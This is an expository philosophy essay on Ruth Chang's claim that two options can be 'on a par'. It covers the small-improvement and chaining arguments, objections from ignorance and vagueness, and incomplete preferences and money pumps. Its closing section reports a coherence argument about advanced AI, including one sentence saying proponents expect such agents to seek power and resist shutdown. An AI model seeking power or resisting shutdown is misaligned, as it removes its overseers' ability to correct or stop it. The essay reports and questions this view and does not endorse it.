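# Ruth Chang's Mozart and Michelangelo: When Two Options Are on a Par

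## The comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo and the small-improvement test

People who compare two things usually expect one of three answers: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued since the 1990s that there is a fourth. Two things may be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. In her standard example, she compares the creativity of the composer Mozart with that of the sculptor and painter Michelangelo.

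It is hard to say whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative because, as Chang (2002) writes in *The Possibility of Parity*, each is better in some respects of creativity and neither is obviously more creative overall. Ordinary choices are often similar, such as the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving, or between an afternoon at the museum and a hike in the woods. Two people can agree on every consideration that matters to such a comparison and still not know how the options compare. Some philosophers attribute this to ignorance, some to incomparability and some to vagueness in the word "better", but nearly all of them assume that comparable things can compare in only three ways. Chang thinks this assumption is false. She also thinks it matters in practice, because in her view nobody can justify a choice between two options unless the options are comparable.

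### Better in what respect?

The claim "Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is incomplete, and it can't be assessed until the speaker specifies whether Mozart is better at chess, at spelling, in creativity or in some other respect. Chang calls the respect in which two things are compared a *covering consideration*. On her account, every comparison has the three-place form "X is better than Y with respect to V."

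Some pairs famously called incomparable can be compared once a covering consideration is specified. Oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy, and cheese is better than chalk as a housewarming gift. Both examples come from Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurable values that she edited. A covering consideration must also apply to both of the things compared. Fried eggs and the number nine, for example, have no aural beauty. Chang calls such pairs "noncomparable" to distinguish them from pairs that fall under a common consideration but might still be incomparable. Mozart and Michelangelo are a pair of the second kind, because creativity applies to both.

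Most covering considerations have parts. Goodness as a career, for example, includes salary, how interesting the work is, colleagues and time for family. Chang allows a covering consideration to be just a stipulated list of whatever is relevant, even if no single quality combines the items. She requires only that the list stay the same throughout an argument.

### The Trichotomy Thesis

Chang attacks the *Trichotomy Thesis*, which holds that if two things are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. The thesis is appealing partly because length works this way. Of any two sticks, either one is longer or they are the same length, and it can seem that beauty or creativity must be similar. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, calls the thesis "eminently plausible" and notes that philosophers often regard it as a conceptual truth. A defender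 of the thesis can still say that two novels are "roughly equally good", so long as this implies that they are exactly equal or that one is slightly better.

One could quickly defend the thesis by defining "comparable" as "better, worse or equally good". Parity would then be impossible by definition, and the dispute would be only about a word. Chang answers with an imaginary philosopher who recognises only two relations, "better than" and "worse than", and so classes equally good things as incomparable. Most people would say that this philosopher has overlooked something, not that he merely uses the word differently. If so, they already have a notion of comparability that does not depend on any list of relations, and it makes sense to ask whether a list of three is complete.

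She explains that notion by distinguishing positive from negative value relations. Positive relations, such as "better than" and "at least as good as", describe how two things relate, while negative ones, such as "not worse than" and "neither better nor equally good", describe only how they do not. Two things are comparable if some positive relation holds between them, and incomparable if only negative ones do. In a later encyclopedia entry, *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Chang (2013) adds that a positive relation ranks the two things. "X is not better than Y" does not rank them, because X might still be worse than Y or just as good.

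The definition rightly leaves open how many positive relations there are, but it is imprecise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, in the revision by Andersson and Hsieh (2025), notes that "positive value relation" has no clear definition and relies on an intuitive grasp. Much therefore depends on whether "on a par" describes a positive relation between Mozart and Michelangelo, or only means that Mozart is not better than Michelangelo, not worse, and not equally good.

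### How the two artists came into the debate

Chang first used Mozart and Michelangelo in her 1997 essay to reply to philosophers who held that some things are incomparable because the values they bear are too diverse. On that view, Mozart's creativity is so tied to music, and Michelangelo's to painting and sculpture, that the two share no basis for comparison. Chang pointed out that Mozart is plainly more creative than Talentlessi, her name for a very bad painter, whose creativity, though slight, is of the same kinds as Michelangelo's. Diversity of values alone therefore cannot make two things incomparable. She concluded that Mozart and Michelangelo are probably comparable, but she did not yet use them as her example of parity, which in that essay was two philosophers competing for a job.

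Chang's doctoral thesis of the same year, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), repeats the passage and also contains a variant with Beethoven and Titian. She dedicated the thesis to Derek Parfit. In the acknowledgements, she recalls raising her hand in his class with a badly stated idea that turned out to resemble one of his. According to her, both were convinced that "better", "worse" and "equally good" did not exhaust the ways of comparing. *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) opens with the question about Mozart and Michelangelo and uses them as the example in its main argument for a fourth relation.

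### Testing for equality

Before anyone can claim that two things are on a par, they have to show that the two are not simply equal. This is the work of the *small-improvement argument*. Chang runs it on a pair of careers, one as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher. Fill in the details so that, as far as possible, neither is better than the other as a career. It would be natural to conclude that they are equally good. Now raise the lawyer's salary by $1,000 and ask whether the legal career has become the better of the two. It seems that it need not have. The argument then runs:

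1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.
2. The legal career plus $1,000 is better than the legal career.
3. The legal career plus $1,000 is not better than the philosophical career.
4. Therefore the legal career and the philosophical career are not equally good, and none of the three standard relations holds between them.

The conclusion also requires a principle that Chang states in the thesis, that equals are substitutable for one another. If two things are equally good, each stands in the same value relations to everything else, so whatever is better than one is better than the other. Suppose the two careers were equally good. The legal career with the raise is better than the legal career without it, so by the principle it would also have to be better than the philosophical career. This contradicts the third premise. Length follows the same principle.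 If two sticks are the same length, anything even slightly longer than the first is also longer than the second.

The thesis also includes a more everyday example. Someone offers you $200 for your favourite old shoes, which you were wearing when you met your spouse. You judge the shoes neither better nor worse than the money. If they were worth exactly $200 to you, $201 would be better than the shoes, but you may well feel that it isn't.

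Anyone using the argument as a test has to check the second premise as well as the third, because a change that improves an option in one respect may not improve it overall. Chang remarks that a life with more pleasure in it may be worse if so much pleasure throws it out of balance. Adding money to a salary is a fairly safe choice of improvement. Even so, Stephen Schiffer and Richard Warner objected that the extra $1,000 might make the job better only as a *legal* career, in which case the covering consideration would shift halfway through the argument. Chang replies by narrowing the consideration from the start. If neither a career in public interest law nor one in corporate law is better as a legal career, and the public interest lawyer gets the raise, it still does not follow that the public interest career is now the better legal career.

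The test can rule out equality but cannot establish it. If the improved option is not better than its rival, the original two were not equal. If it is better, the original two may have been equal, or the improvement may have been too large to reveal that they were not. This is a reason to keep the improvement small, and the raise in the 1997 essay was only ten dollars.

Chang traces the argument to Ronald de Sousa, who stated it in terms of a person's preferences and indifference. She also cites later uses by Joseph Raz, whose example was a choice between life as a lawyer and life as a clarinettist, and by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who applied it to the strength of moral requirements. The idea is older in the case of preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is a hint of it in Leonard Savage's work of 1954 and a version in a 1958 paper by R. Duncan Luce, who credited Howard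 Raiffa. In that setting the result is a preferential gap, in which the person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them. Raz and Sinnott-Armstrong took the argument to establish incomparability, which is the right conclusion if the Trichotomy Thesis is true. Chang accepts their premises but rejects the thesis.

### Mozart with a small improvement

Chang's article makes the small-improvement argument using careers, then supposes, with the words "Let us suppose", that it also applies to Mozart and Michelangelo. She never describes an improved Mozart. The explicit version that many readers know comes from later summaries, such as S. Matthew Liao's blog post *Parity of Value* (2007), which introduces "Mozart+", a Mozart with some small improvement that bears on creative genius. Mozart+ is better than Mozart in that respect but not better than Michelangelo, so Mozart and Michelangelo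 were not equals to begin with. By 2014 the example was widely known, and *Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) adds merely possible sculptors more creative than Mozart to a diagram of the case.

The blog post offers a small model to show that all the premises can be true together. Mozart gets 100 points for music and none for art, Mozart+ gets 101 for music and none for art, and Michelangelo gets none for music and 100 for art. The model leaves partly open how much each dimension counts, and one artist is better only if he comes out ahead on every acceptable weighting. If, for illustration, music may count for anything from 40 to 60 per cent of the total, Mozart+ beats Mozart on every weighting. Against Michelangelo, Mozart+ wins by 60.6 to 40 when music counts for 60 per cent, and loses by 40.4 to 60 when it counts for 40 per cent. So Mozart+ is not better than Michelangelo, worse than him or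 equal to him. With these numbers Mozart would need more than 150 points for music to beat Michelangelo on every weighting, so one extra point is far too few.

This proves that the premises are consistent, but it gives no reason to believe they are true of the actual Mozart and Michelangelo. To believe that, one still has to judge that neither man was more creative than the other, and that a slightly more creative Mozart would not have been more creative than Michelangelo.

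### The version with a dollar

The argument from careers has a similar weakness, since it relies on a judgment about one difficult pair. Chang therefore gives an abstract version, which starts from her suggestion that when two careers are very different in kind, an extra dollar of salary cannot turn the worse one into the better one.

If only its pay varies, the legal career is better than the philosophical career when the salary is high enough and worse when it is low enough. The possible salaries form a scale that rises one dollar at a time. If every legal career on this scale were either better or worse than the philosophical career, then at some step one more dollar would turn a worse career into a better one. The starting thought rules out such a step, so some legal career on the scale, L\*, is neither better nor worse than the philosophical career.

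If L\* and the philosophical career were equally good, L\* plus fifty cents would be better than the philosophical career, and L\* minus fifty cents would be worse. But these two legal careers differ by only a dollar, so a dollar would take a career from worse to better, contrary to the earlier claim that it can't. L\* and the philosophical career are therefore not equally good, and none of the three relations holds between them.

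Two legal careers that differ only in pay cannot both be equal to the philosophical one, since the better-paid legal career is better than the other. The legal career can therefore equal the philosophical one at one salary at most. But the starting thought requires a range of salaries, at least a dollar wide, over which the legal career is neither better nor worse than the philosophical one, so equality cannot explain the whole range.

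Two limits on the argument make it easier to accept. It needs only a few pairs of careers to behave this way to show that sometimes none of the three relations holds. It also allows that a dollar might lift a career from being worse than its rival to being neither better nor worse, and that many dollars can certainly make it better. Someone who thinks that careers can be ranked as exactly as lengths will still reject the starting premise, and say that some particular dollar is decisive even if nobody could find out which. The premise also resembles the one in the ancient paradox of the heap, that taking away one grain never turns a heap into something else. Chang spends about a third of her article on the worry this raises.

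### A difference that favours neither side

The argument so far shows only that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is better and that they are not equally good. Chang's 1997 essay also sketches what parity is, starting from the idea of an evaluative difference between two things. Such a difference may be zero or nonzero, and it may be biased, meaning that it favours one of the two things, or unbiased. When one thing is better than another, the difference is nonzero and favours the better one. When they are equally good, the difference is zero and favours neither. When they are on a par, the difference is nonzero but still favours neither. If they are incomparable, there is no evaluative difference between them, not even a zero one.

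Chang compares parity to a distance without a direction. London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, whichever city one starts from. In a diagram adapted from Adam Morton, she places four things at the corners of a diamond. The thing at the top is better than the other three, and the thing at the bottom is worse. The things on the left and right are level but some way apart, and the horizontal line between them represents parity. Equally good things would occupy the same spot.

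Carlson finds all this "sketchy and somewhat obscure", and he makes a good objection to the analogy with distance. A single thing can be more or less good, long or expensive, whereas distance is a relation between two things. One city can be more northerly than another, but no city is "distancier" than another. If we repair the analogy by letting distance stand for some property of each city, such as how far north it lies, then one city has more of that property and the difference again favours one of them. Chang might reply that things on a par differ in the quality of their value, not its quantity. Carlson doubts that this would help. If things can be better, worse or equal only when their value is of the same quality, then a difference in quality seems to be what makes them incomparable.

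Chang presents the 1997 account as a brief intuitive sketch, and in 2002 she describes her argument for the possibility of parity as only half of the case for it, the other half being an explanation of what the relation is. Carlson proposes to define parity using only "better than". In outline, A and B are on a par when neither is better than the other and some third thing, C, is better than one of them, say A, and only just fails to be better than B (or is worse than A and only just fails to be worse than B). C only just fails to be better than B when it is not better than B, but either everything better than C is better than B or everything worse than B is worse than C. The definition excludes equally good pairs, since nothing can be better than one of two equals without being better than both.

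Parity also differs logically from equality. If A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C, but the same does not hold for parity. The legal career with the raise may be on a par with the philosophical career, and the philosophical career on a par with the legal career without the raise, even though the legal career is better with the raise. Carlson reports that Chang confirmed to him that she understands parity this way. His definition cannot by itself show that the pairs it picks out are comparable. To show this, he borrows an argument from Chang in which comparability survives a series of small changes, and he grants that a committed defender of the Trichotomy Thesis would reject its first step.

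## Ruling out ignorance, incomparability and vagueness

Someone can agree with Chang about the small-improvement test and still explain the result without a fourth relation. Perhaps one of the two artists was more creative and we can't tell which. Perhaps they are incomparable, or perhaps "more creative" is vague and they are a borderline case. Chang argues for parity by ruling out these explanations, so a weak argument against any one of them weakens her case.

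### Ignorance

The small-improvement test works best on very different things, which are also the things people find hardest to compare. Perhaps all anyone can reasonably conclude about a legal and a philosophical career is that they don't know which is better, with or without the extra $1,000. Donald Regan raised this objection against Joseph Raz in 1989, and it doesn't depend on any general doubt about human knowledge. Chang calls it simple but powerful, and thinks no defender of incomparability had properly answered it.

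She begins with a case in which the person judging can hardly be wrong. You taste Sumatra Gold coffee, which is sharp and pungent, and Pearl Jasmine tea, which is soothing and fragrant, and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better to you than the first jasmine, but still not better than the coffee. You have first-person authority over how the drinks taste to you, meaning that your own judgment normally settles the matter. To explain this case by ignorance, Regan would have to say that one drink tastes better to you and that you cannot, even in principle, find out which.

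Jeff McMahan suggested to Chang that the memory of the coffee might fade before one tastes the tea, as had happened to him with whiskeys. To avoid this problem, she offers the example of two dresses, one blue and one red, both in view at once. Another worry is that the improvement might be too slight to notice. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang compares lemon sorbet with apple pie. The taster adds whipped cream and cinnamon until the pie is definitely better than it was, and only then compares it with the sorbet again.

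If this works, none of the three standard relations holds between at least one pair of things, and one pair is enough for the next stage of Chang's argument. But tasters have authority only over their own experience. Chang extends this authority to a choice between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache, where the question is which hurts more. Nobody has such authority over which of two careers is better, or over whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. A sceptic could also accept your authority when you say that the coffee is nicer but doubt it when you say that neither drink is, because someone who couldn't tell might say the same.

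For cases without such authority, Chang imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates, Aye and Bea. Future merit is hard to predict, so the committee asks only who has shown more philosophical talent in her writing so far. The members study and discuss the work, scrutinize the letters of recommendation and collect outside opinions. They conclude that neither has shown more talent than the other. Chang insists that they are not uncertain, because they have positive evidence that neither is better, rather than merely lacking evidence that one is. Anyone who attributes the conclusion to ignorance has to say that the committee is mistaken, along with everyone else who carefully reaches this kind of conclusion. Unrelated slips would not explain such a regular error, and the members did not infer that neither is better merely because they couldn't find out which was.

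Chang claims only that the committee has some warrant for its conclusion, which seems right. But if Aye were more talented by a margin too small for any committee to detect, an equally careful committee would reach the same verdict. To rule out a tie, the members would also have to compare a slightly improved Aye with Bea. In 2017 Chang proposed that such judgments need only "practical certainty", which is enough confidence to act on given what is at stake. You need far more confidence to be practically certain that you didn't leave a baby in the car than that you turned off the kitchen lights. This is a sensible standard for deciding what to do, but Regan's doubt is about how the options really compare, and someone can be certain enough to act and still be wrong. The version of the argument with a dollar is a better reply to him, because it requires no verdict on any particular pair.

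### From Talentlessi to Michelangelo

Suppose, then, that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and that they are not equally creative. Raz would conclude that they are incomparable. Chang replies with the *Chaining Argument*, which starts from Talentlessi, now a very bad sculptor:

1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
2. A series of possible sculptors runs from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo. Each differs from the one before by a small change in a single respect of creativity, and is otherwise identical.
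3. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
4. Therefore Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

Since none of the three standard relations holds between them, they must be comparable in some fourth way.

The third step relies on Chang's Small Unidimensional Difference Principle, that a small change in one respect cannot make two very different things incomparable if they were comparable before. It is hard to believe, for example, that a career in hang-gliding and one in corporate law could become incomparable because one of them got slightly better in one way. Chang does not assume that whenever A is comparable with B, and B with C, A is comparable with C. If she did, she would not need the series, since Talentlessi is comparable with both artists.

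The second step can fail, because a long run of small changes may introduce a new value. Suppose a lawyer's salary rises from $82,000 to $515,600, which Chang gives as the average income of the richest 1 per cent of American households. At some point the career also offers membership of the upper class, so the careers no longer differ only in salary. Chang suggests adding a little of the new value, or a poor version of it, to the earlier careers. Or one could build two series, improving one option and worsening the other until they are clearly comparable. She needs only one series without the problem, and thinks the sculptors provide it.

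Chang also limits her principle, prompted by an anonymous referee. Suppose, as many economists have since the 1930s, that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's. A Pareto rule still ranks one state of affairs above another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Two states are incomparable if neither is better by this rule and at least one person's well-being differs between them. For example, if each pair of numbers gives a first person's well-being and then a second person's, (10, 9) and (9, 10) are incomparable. Raising the first person in (9, 10) from 9 to 10 gives (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9). A small change in one respect has made the two states comparable, and reversing it would make them incomparable again. Chang therefore restricts her principle to cases in which the relevant respects trade off against one another.

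Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, argues that the principle fails for ordinary careers too. Career A scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, while career B scores 5 for salary and 10 for environment. To show that A and B are comparable, Chang would start from a career C with salary 1 and environment 5, which is worse than B, and raise its salary in small steps towards A's. Until the salary passes 5, the improved career is no better than B in either respect, so one can rank it below B without weighing salary against environment. At 6 it pays more than B but has the worse environment, so the comparison now requires a trade-off. The two sides dispute whether anyone can make that trade-off, and the easy comparisons at lower salaries are no evidence either way.

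Chang's limit looks like an answer, since salary and working environment are her own example of things that people trade off. Boot therefore tries starting the series higher, with C at salary 6 and environment 5. C still seems worse than B, but to say so is already to weigh one point of salary against five of environment, which a defender of incomparability denies we can do. If C pays only a few cents more than B, then B is clearly better, but only because a few cents are negligible, and the sums further up the series are not negligible. Boot calls the inference from negligible amounts to significant ones the "insignificant amount fallacy".

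Boot is less convincing about a career that pays noticeably more than B but has a dreadful working environment. Most people would call it worse than B, and would be making a real trade-off. Boot doubts that it would be irrational to choose the better-paid job. He says that even if it would be, only B is a rational choice at the bottom of the series, while either career is at the top, and that several philosophers take this as a sign of incomparability.

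So Chang's limit answers only part of the objection. People can evidently trade off salary and environment when the balance is lopsided, but her principle also covers close cases. In Liao's scoring model, Mozart again has 100 points for music, which counts for 40 to 60 per cent, with art counting for the rest. The sculptors now have points only for art, up to 100. On every weighting, Mozart beats a sculptor with 66 points, though only by 40 to 39.6 when music counts for 40 per cent. On that weighting he loses to a sculptor with 67 points, by 40 to 40.2, but he still wins on others. Music and art trade off throughout, yet Mozart stops being clearly better at a definite point. Chang would say that he and the sculptor with 67 points are on a par, and Raz that they are incomparable. Adding that the two respects trade off doesn't help, unless this already means that every trade-off yields a comparison,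 in which case the limit assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

Boot also thinks the two artists are a poor example, because Talentlessi may be worse than Mozart in every respect of creativity, so comparing them requires no trade-off. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, a chapter in a 2022 collection, Chang considers Henrik Andersson's related charge of question-begging. She denies it, but says in the end she can only urge readers to think of suitable cases for themselves, and suggests Mozart and Michelangelo as one.

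### Vagueness in "better" and in "comparable"

A word is vague when it has borderline cases, such as a man with so little hair that it is unclear whether "bald" applies to him. *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome 1997) asks whether comparisons can be unclear in the same way. Churches could be arranged in order of impressiveness, from St Peter's in Rome down to an unimpressive chapel, and each compared with Stonehenge. The top churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and the bottom ones are less impressive, but for some in the middle there is no determinate answer. If it is false that these churches are more impressive than Stonehenge and also false that they are less impressive, Broome calls the indeterminacy hard. Parity and incomparability would both be examples of it. If the two claims are neither true nor false, the indeterminacy is soft, and the middle zone consists entirely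 of vague cases.

Broome argues against hard indeterminacy from his "collapsing principle", on which X is greater than Y if it is false that Y is greater than X and not false that X is greater than Y. Suppose that Canberra has to name a suburb after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one, and the two candidates are Exe and Wye. It is false that Wye is greater, but not false that Exe is greater. Exe should obviously get the suburb, and Broome thinks this would not be obvious unless Exe were greater. Now consider a church near the upper edge of the middle zone, where it is false that Stonehenge is more impressive than the church and unclear whether the church is more impressive than Stonehenge. The principle implies that the church is more impressive, so the case was not unclear after all. Any zone of hard indeterminacy must therefore have perfectly sharp edges, which is difficult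 to believe.

Elson's counterexample to the principle comes from his own holiday plans. He prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland is not, and France is a borderline case. It is false that Ireland is a better destination than France, and unclear whether France is better than Ireland. The principle then implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, which requires France to be definitely large. But the same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, which appears in the same collection as Chang's chapter, Broome accepts the counterexample but considers it contrived.

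Broome now relies more on gradation. In the middle of a steadily improving series, each item seems closer than the last to being better than the fixed item they are all compared with. Vagueness would explain this, because a higher item counts as better on more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. In a zone of hard indeterminacy, every item is equally and definitely not better. Broome regards this evidence as inconclusive. Chang objects that we can't always arrange things like careers in a steadily improving order, since a small change may introduce a new value or make the whole career worse. Her own argument uses a similar series, but she needs only one such series, whereas Broome's conclusion covers every hard case.

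Elson separately objects that the Chaining Argument has the form of a *sorites*, the paradox of the heap. In one example, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes anyone rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. Chang acknowledges the resemblance but points out that sound arguments can have this form too. For example, 0 is a natural number and adding 1 to a natural number gives another, so every number reached this way is natural. She also suggests that "comparable", unlike "bald", does not come in degrees. But she admits that this may not be decisive, and concentrates on showing that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative".

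Elson replies that Mozart and Michelangelo don't have to be comparable. Suppose that Michelangelo is definitely incomparable with Mozart, Talentlessi is definitely comparable with Mozart, and the border between comparable and incomparable sculptors is blurry. No single small change would then seem to end comparability, just as no single pound seems to make anyone rich. Chang's principle would look obvious even though it was false. If the border is sharp, the principle contradicts the view she is arguing against, and the series of sculptors adds nothing. Elson does not claim to have refuted parity, and he concedes that he has not proved the argument to be a sorites, since he would already have to know that the two artists are incomparable.

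In 2022 Chang replied that "comparable" cannot be vague unless one of the relations that make things comparable is vague too. Elson can agree, because on his view some sculptors are borderline cases of being less creative than Mozart, though Michelangelo isn't one of them. Broome's collapsing principle would have been a better defence, because it rules out a zone of incomparability with vague boundaries. Unfortunately for Chang, it also rules out a zone of parity with vague boundaries.

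### Jack, Jill and the coin

Chang gives two arguments that the artists are not a borderline case of "more creative". One is that we are inclined to judge borderline cases either way. Someone willing to call a borderline bald man bald is about as willing to call him not bald, but the hiring committee is inclined only to deny that Aye is more talented than Bea.

Chang puts more weight on how people may settle borderline cases and hard comparisons. Suppose Jack has to sort things into two piles, depending on whether a word is true of them. He knows all the relevant facts, and the result has no consequences. Herbert is borderline bald, and Chang thinks Jack may choose his pile by flipping a coin. If Jack calls Herbert bald and Jill calls him not bald, they don't really disagree. But Jack can't flip a coin to decide whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo. If he says yes and Jill says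 no, they really disagree and can give each other reasons. Choosing a precise weighting of the respects of creativity at random wouldn't help, since Jill could dispute the weighting. Chang says that an arbitrary ruling here leaves a "resolutional remainder", meaning that the question is still open afterwards. She thinks the same is true when people ask which of two china patterns is prettier, so high stakes don't explain the difference.

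The contrast is persuasive, but it counts only against vagueness. A coin toss would also leave the question open if one artist were more creative and nobody knew which, or if the two were incomparable.

Value terms might also be both vague and open to real dispute. W. B. Gallie called some concepts "essentially contested", meaning that people can argue about almost any application of them. If creativity is such a concept, Jack and Jill may have a real disagreement even about a borderline case. Chang replies that every existing account of vagueness lets people settle borderline cases arbitrarily, so anyone who makes an exception for value terms needs a new account. She later adds that vagueness would then explain nothing, because the same question about the two artists would remain even if the word were made precise.

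This shifts the burden of proof but doesn't show that nobody could meet it. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, tries to shift it back by arguing that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases even without the collapsing principle. Chang answers that people who disagree about, for example, how to weigh the parts of justice are having a substantive moral dispute, not just making a word precise in different ways.

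Zeller (2025), in *Against metaphysics by fiat*, disputes the other side of the contrast, arguing that a coin cannot settle whether Herbert is bald either. Herbert resembles both bald men and men who are not bald, and each resemblance is a reason to classify him accordingly. If he is more like the men who are not bald, calling him bald goes against the stronger reason. If the resemblances balance exactly, both reasons remain after the coin has landed. Zeller contrasts Herbert with a ball that lands on the goal line in a game whose rules don't cover the case. Nobody there has a reason to decide either way, and a free decision might settle the matter.

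Zeller supports this with experiments in which people classify a series of coloured patches. They may call a patch in the middle yellow if they started from orange, and not yellow if they started from yellow. Zeller infers that people classify borderline cases by resemblance, and that it is reasonable to do so. But the results also fit Chang's view, since people whose verdict depends on where they started seem to treat either verdict as acceptable. The argument from resemblance is stronger without the experiments. If the argument is right, the fact that a question remains open after a coin flip is no evidence against vagueness. Chang then loses her main reason for denying that Mozart and Michelangelo are a borderline case, though they could still be on a par.

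## Trading between options on a par: incomplete preferences and coherence arguments

Decision theorists mostly work with preferences rather than judgments of value, and they usually assume that an agent's preferences are *complete*. An agent weakly prefers X to Y if it wants X at least as much as Y. Its preferences are complete if, for any two options, it weakly prefers at least one to the other. If it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, it strictly prefers X. If it weakly prefers each to the other, it is indifferent. If it weakly prefers neither, it has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete. Someone who thinks that a legal and a philosophical career are on a par, and whose preferences follow her judgment, has a preferential gap between them.

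She still has to pick one career, so we can't tell from her choice alone whether she has a gap or is indifferent. The small-improvement test can help. Elliott Thornley contrasts two pots of ten dollar bills with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Adding a bill to either pot settles which pot to take, but adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) points out that without this difference, the distinction between gaps and indifference would have no practical importance, because an ordinary agent that had gaps wherever it is now indifferent would be no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must survive at least some slight worsening of one option.

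The test is inconclusive because complete preferences can produce the same pattern if they are not transitive. You might be indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and still indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar, though you would rather not pay the dollar. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact rationality conditions under which such cases reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the cases need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying relation is complete.

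### A model with three drinks

Suppose someone scores three drinks for how soothing and how bracing they are. Hot tea gets (8, 3), warm tea (7, 3) and coffee (3, 8). She prefers one drink to another only if it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on one, so she prefers hot tea to warm tea but has no preference between coffee and either tea. Her preferences have these gaps because she has no fixed rate for trading one scale against the other. If she added the scores instead, hot tea and coffee would each get 11 and warm tea 10, so she would be indifferent between hot tea and coffee and would prefer coffee to warm tea.

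The model fits incomparability as well as parity. Her rule is the Pareto rule, described earlier as a source of incomparability, with scales in place of people. It gives a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Chang argues that partial orderings "underdescribe" the attitudes a rational agent can have. Such an ordering leaves tea and coffee unranked whether someone judges them to be on a par or incomparable. Chang also doubts that standard utility functions, which give every option a number, could capture the attitude that goes with parity. This is a fair complaint about the model as a description of what people think, but it matters less for trading, because the arguments there depend only on what an agent does and does not prefer.

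Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) say in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that orthodox decision theory provides no guidance for an agent with incomplete preferences and classes it as irrational. They think the theory needs revising because such preferences are ubiquitous in ordinary life. The main argument against revising it is that an agent with incomplete preferences can trade its way to a worse position.

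### The merit pump

Chang gave an example of such trading in her 1997 essay. You are about to drink a cup of hot, fresh tea when someone offers you coffee for it. Suppose the two are incomparable in taste and you may justifiably swap. Before you take a sip, the same person offers to swap the coffee for a cup of tea that is less hot and less fresh than the first. This tea is also incomparable with the coffee, so you may swap again. You end up with tea that you think is less tasty than the tea you started with. Chang writes that if this happened with enough other goods, it would leave us with "lives barely worth living". She calls an agent who trades this way a "merit pump", by analogy with the money pump of decision theory, in which the agent loses money.

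Chang was arguing against philosophers who hold that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. One of them, Joseph Raz, thinks that reason identifies the eligible options and the will then picks one. Chang challenges them to explain, without an ad hoc rule, why practical reason forbids the series of trades. She herself holds that a justified choice always depends on a comparison, so if tea and coffee are incomparable, nothing justifies even the first swap. A drawback of this answer is that nothing justifies keeping the tea either.

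The same trades are also a problem for parity. In 2002 Chang says that a choice between things on a par can be justified, but she leaves open how. If parity permits either choice, then someone who thinks coffee is on a par with both teas may swap twice and end up with warm tea. Equality would rule out the second swap, but parity doesn't, because two options can stay on a par when one gets slightly worse. So the pump gives no reason to prefer parity to incomparability, unless Chang has an account of choosing between things on a par that her opponents can't also apply to incomparable things.

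In a note to the essay, Chang suggests some ways out. Elijah Millgram holds that the justification of a choice depends on past choices, which might rule out the second swap. Chang also refers to Edward McClennen and Warren Quinn, who discuss closely related problems. McClennen defends *resolute choice*, in which an agent picks the best plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer to deviate. Quinn describes a "self-torturer" who accepts money for each imperceptible increase in an electric current and ends up in agony. Quinn thinks the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. The tea drinker needs less resolve than either of them describes. If she plans to take the coffee and stop, she never has to act against a preference, because she doesn't prefer warm tea to coffee.

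### The coherence argument and Thornley's reply

Money pumps have a further use in the debate about advanced AI. An agent maximises expected utility if it gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by the outcomes' probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest total. One coherence argument runs as follows:

1. An agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about, and better in none.
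2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore they will be representable as maximising expected utility.

People who make this argument often add that such agents would seek power and resist shutdown. If the argument works, advanced agents won't have preferential gaps, because a single utility function can't represent preferences like the drinker's. If "no preference" meant equal utility, hot tea and warm tea would each have the same utility as coffee, and so as each other, but she prefers the hot tea.

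Thornley replies that no theorem establishes the first premise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which is completeness. Their theorem isn't about dominated strategies. The complete class theorem is, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. Some critics answered that every theorem has assumptions, and that one which assumes completeness can still count as a coherence theorem. This is a reasonable point about terminology, but the argument still needs a reason to expect completeness.

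Thornley observes that the drinker's preferences permit the losing trades in the pump but don't require them. At the first step, she can keep the hot tea or swap it for coffee. If she swaps, she can then keep the coffee or take the warm tea. Thornley proposes that such agents follow a policy of never choosing an option they disprefer to one they have already turned down. Once the drinker has given up hot tea, the policy rules out warm tea, so she keeps the coffee. She ends up with either hot tea or coffee, and never acts against a preference.

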